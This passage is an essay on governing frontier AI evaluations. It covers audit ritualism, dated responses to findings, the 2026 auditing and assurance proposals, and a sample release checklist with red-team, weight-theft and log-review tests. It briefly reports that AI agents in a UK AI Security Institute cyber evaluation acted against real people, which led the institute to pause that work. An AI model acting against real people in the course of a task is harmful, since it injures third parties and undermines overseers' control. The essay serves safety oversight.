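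Outside assessment can also become a ritual. A company could count the days evaluators spent in its offices, much as Ontario counted completed checklists. Leading companies have now committed to letting evaluators in, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. Aswad (2026) raises the same question about Anthropic's approach in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*.

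Assessors may learn to avoid awkward questions if their next contract depends on the company they are assessing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### A dated response to each adverse finding

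Findings can fail to inform decisions if a developer is free to receive them and do nothing. To prevent this, the developer can promise to answer each adverse finding by a set date, saying either what it will change, who is responsible and when they will finish, or why it disagrees. Outsiders could then tell whether the developer had fixed the problem privately, rejected the finding for a reason or ignored it. The Belfer Center could not tell these apart for most of the findings it studied.

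In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing, and it described the work that remained.

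The Institute judged its own progress, although with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. An evaluator also has less to lose from a pause than a company with a product to sell. Still, the example shows why a condition can work better than a deadline alone. Staff can miss a deadline without much consequence, but the Institute could not run its riskiest tests until it had finished the repairs.

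Requiring a developer to respond to findings does not give it the staff to fix them, as the unfinished improvement plans at the Dutch hospital show. If assessors report ten problems a month and engineers can fix six, 48 will be waiting after a year. The developer therefore needs to rank the findings and openly decline some of them. Otherwise staff will probably close them with phrases like "noted" and "under review", which would satisfy the rule without fixing anything. An auditor can check a few closed findings each year by repeating the original test.

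### What the 2026 proposals would require

Many of these remedies appear in proposals from 2026, which differ mostly in who does the checking and what makes the developer cooperate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most ambitious proposal. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which is about the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

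Protection against deception would do little about ritual compliance, because the people involved are honest. The proposal's broad scope is more useful, since auditors would also interview staff and look at how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" and suggest, among other safeguards, a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This suggestion fits Power's observation that the usual response to doubts about auditing is more auditing.

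An Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes these as compliance audits. If the auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, they could pass one that runs every promised test and ignores the results.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of California's law by Scott Singer and colleagues, considers what governments should do while the evidence is poor. Acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the study, California still has to decide how detailed a safety framework should be. The kind of detail also matters, because naming dozens of tests gives officials something easy to check but makes those tests hard to drop. A framework that specifies who decides, on what evidence and by when would be harder to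 follow mechanically.

Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Instead, it will help companies develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

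*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. Brookings' question applies to both voluntary and statutory access, since a legal right of access does not improve the resulting evidence.

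### Fixed requirements or room for judgement

Supporters of fixed requirements want comparable results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit each model to an outside auditor at least a week before release, and that the auditor commit to publishing the results at launch. A company that thought the standard set-up understated its model's abilities could have the auditor also test the model with the company's own tools, and the auditor would report both scores. This would make it harder for a developer to change its method when it dislikes a result.

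Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises an argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them. On this view, leaving the response to the developer's judgement defeats the purpose of testing.

Those who favour judgement reply that the tests go out of date too quickly to write into rules. Anthropic now learns very little from the virology questions that were informative in 2024. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and some leading AI companies as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open.

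This debate mixes two separate questions, whether rules should be compulsory and how detailed they should be. Australia's nursing home standards, for example, were broad but compulsory. Someone can therefore agree with Alfour that developers should be obliged to act on warnings, and with the Institute that nobody yet knows enough to set a fixed list of tests.

The Colorado observations from surgery suggest that checklist items with a fixed answer are more likely to get done, but that a checklist made up only of such items would leave out the most valuable conversations.

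It seems best to standardise the evaluation process but not most of the tests. Every developer could be required to write down its decisions before testing, reply to assessors and answer findings by a stated date, while evaluators remained free to change what they test. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same for auditors, who would follow a standard process but choose their own methods. When Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks, they found much more good practice to standardise in governance than in risk analysis, which also supports this approach.

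If developers choose their own tests, they could pick ones their models are bound to pass, so this approach would not satisfy people who distrust developers' judgement altogether. Letting an outside assessor choose some of the tests would address part of that objection. A small set of common tests, replaced every year or so, would address another part by allowing some comparison between companies.

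### A rewritten release checklist

The table below applies the remedies to the earlier example of a release checklist, with illustrative numbers. The developer is imaginary, and its recent models all beat human experts at virology and already have safeguards against biological misuse. Each item would also need a named person responsible for it, and someone outside the launch team should keep a dated copy of the checklist from before testing begins.

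| Item | Reason | What the developer will do with the result | When the item expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the classifiers, and have outside testers attack the model with them on and off | Classifiers protect people only if they work | Delay the release if testers get dangerous help with the classifiers on; repair the model if it stops refusing with them off | When the model or the classifiers change |
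| Limit who can copy the model, and have a tester without permission try to copy it | A thief could remove the safeguards | Pause work on the model if the tester succeeds, until staff have fixed the weakness | After six months |
| ~~Run the virology questions~~ | No plausible score would change the safeguards | Bring the test back if anyone proposes weaker safeguards | Already expired |
| Have experts work through weapons scenarios with the model | The model may offer insights that few specialists could | Restrict the model to vetted organisations if the median rating is 3 or more out of 4; otherwise keep the current safeguards | After a year, or at the next large jump in ability |
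| Read the suspicious logs and a random sample of the rest, including some seeded faults | Real use can reveal behaviour that tests do not | Investigate any real problem before launch; repeat the review if readers miss more than one seeded fault in five | At each release |
| Release the model to a few vetted organisations first | A small release limits the damage and shows what goes wrong | Widen access after four weeks, unless a serious report still needs an answer | When access widens |
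| Have someone outside the launch team write the best case against release | The people who wrote the safety argument will tend to see its strengths | The approver answers every point in writing before signing | At each release, when someone new takes over |
| Answer every adverse finding from outside assessors | A finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it | Repair, dispute or decline it by a stated date; hold the release for serious findings without an answer | When a repeat test confirms the repair, or the developer publishes its reasons for doing nothing |
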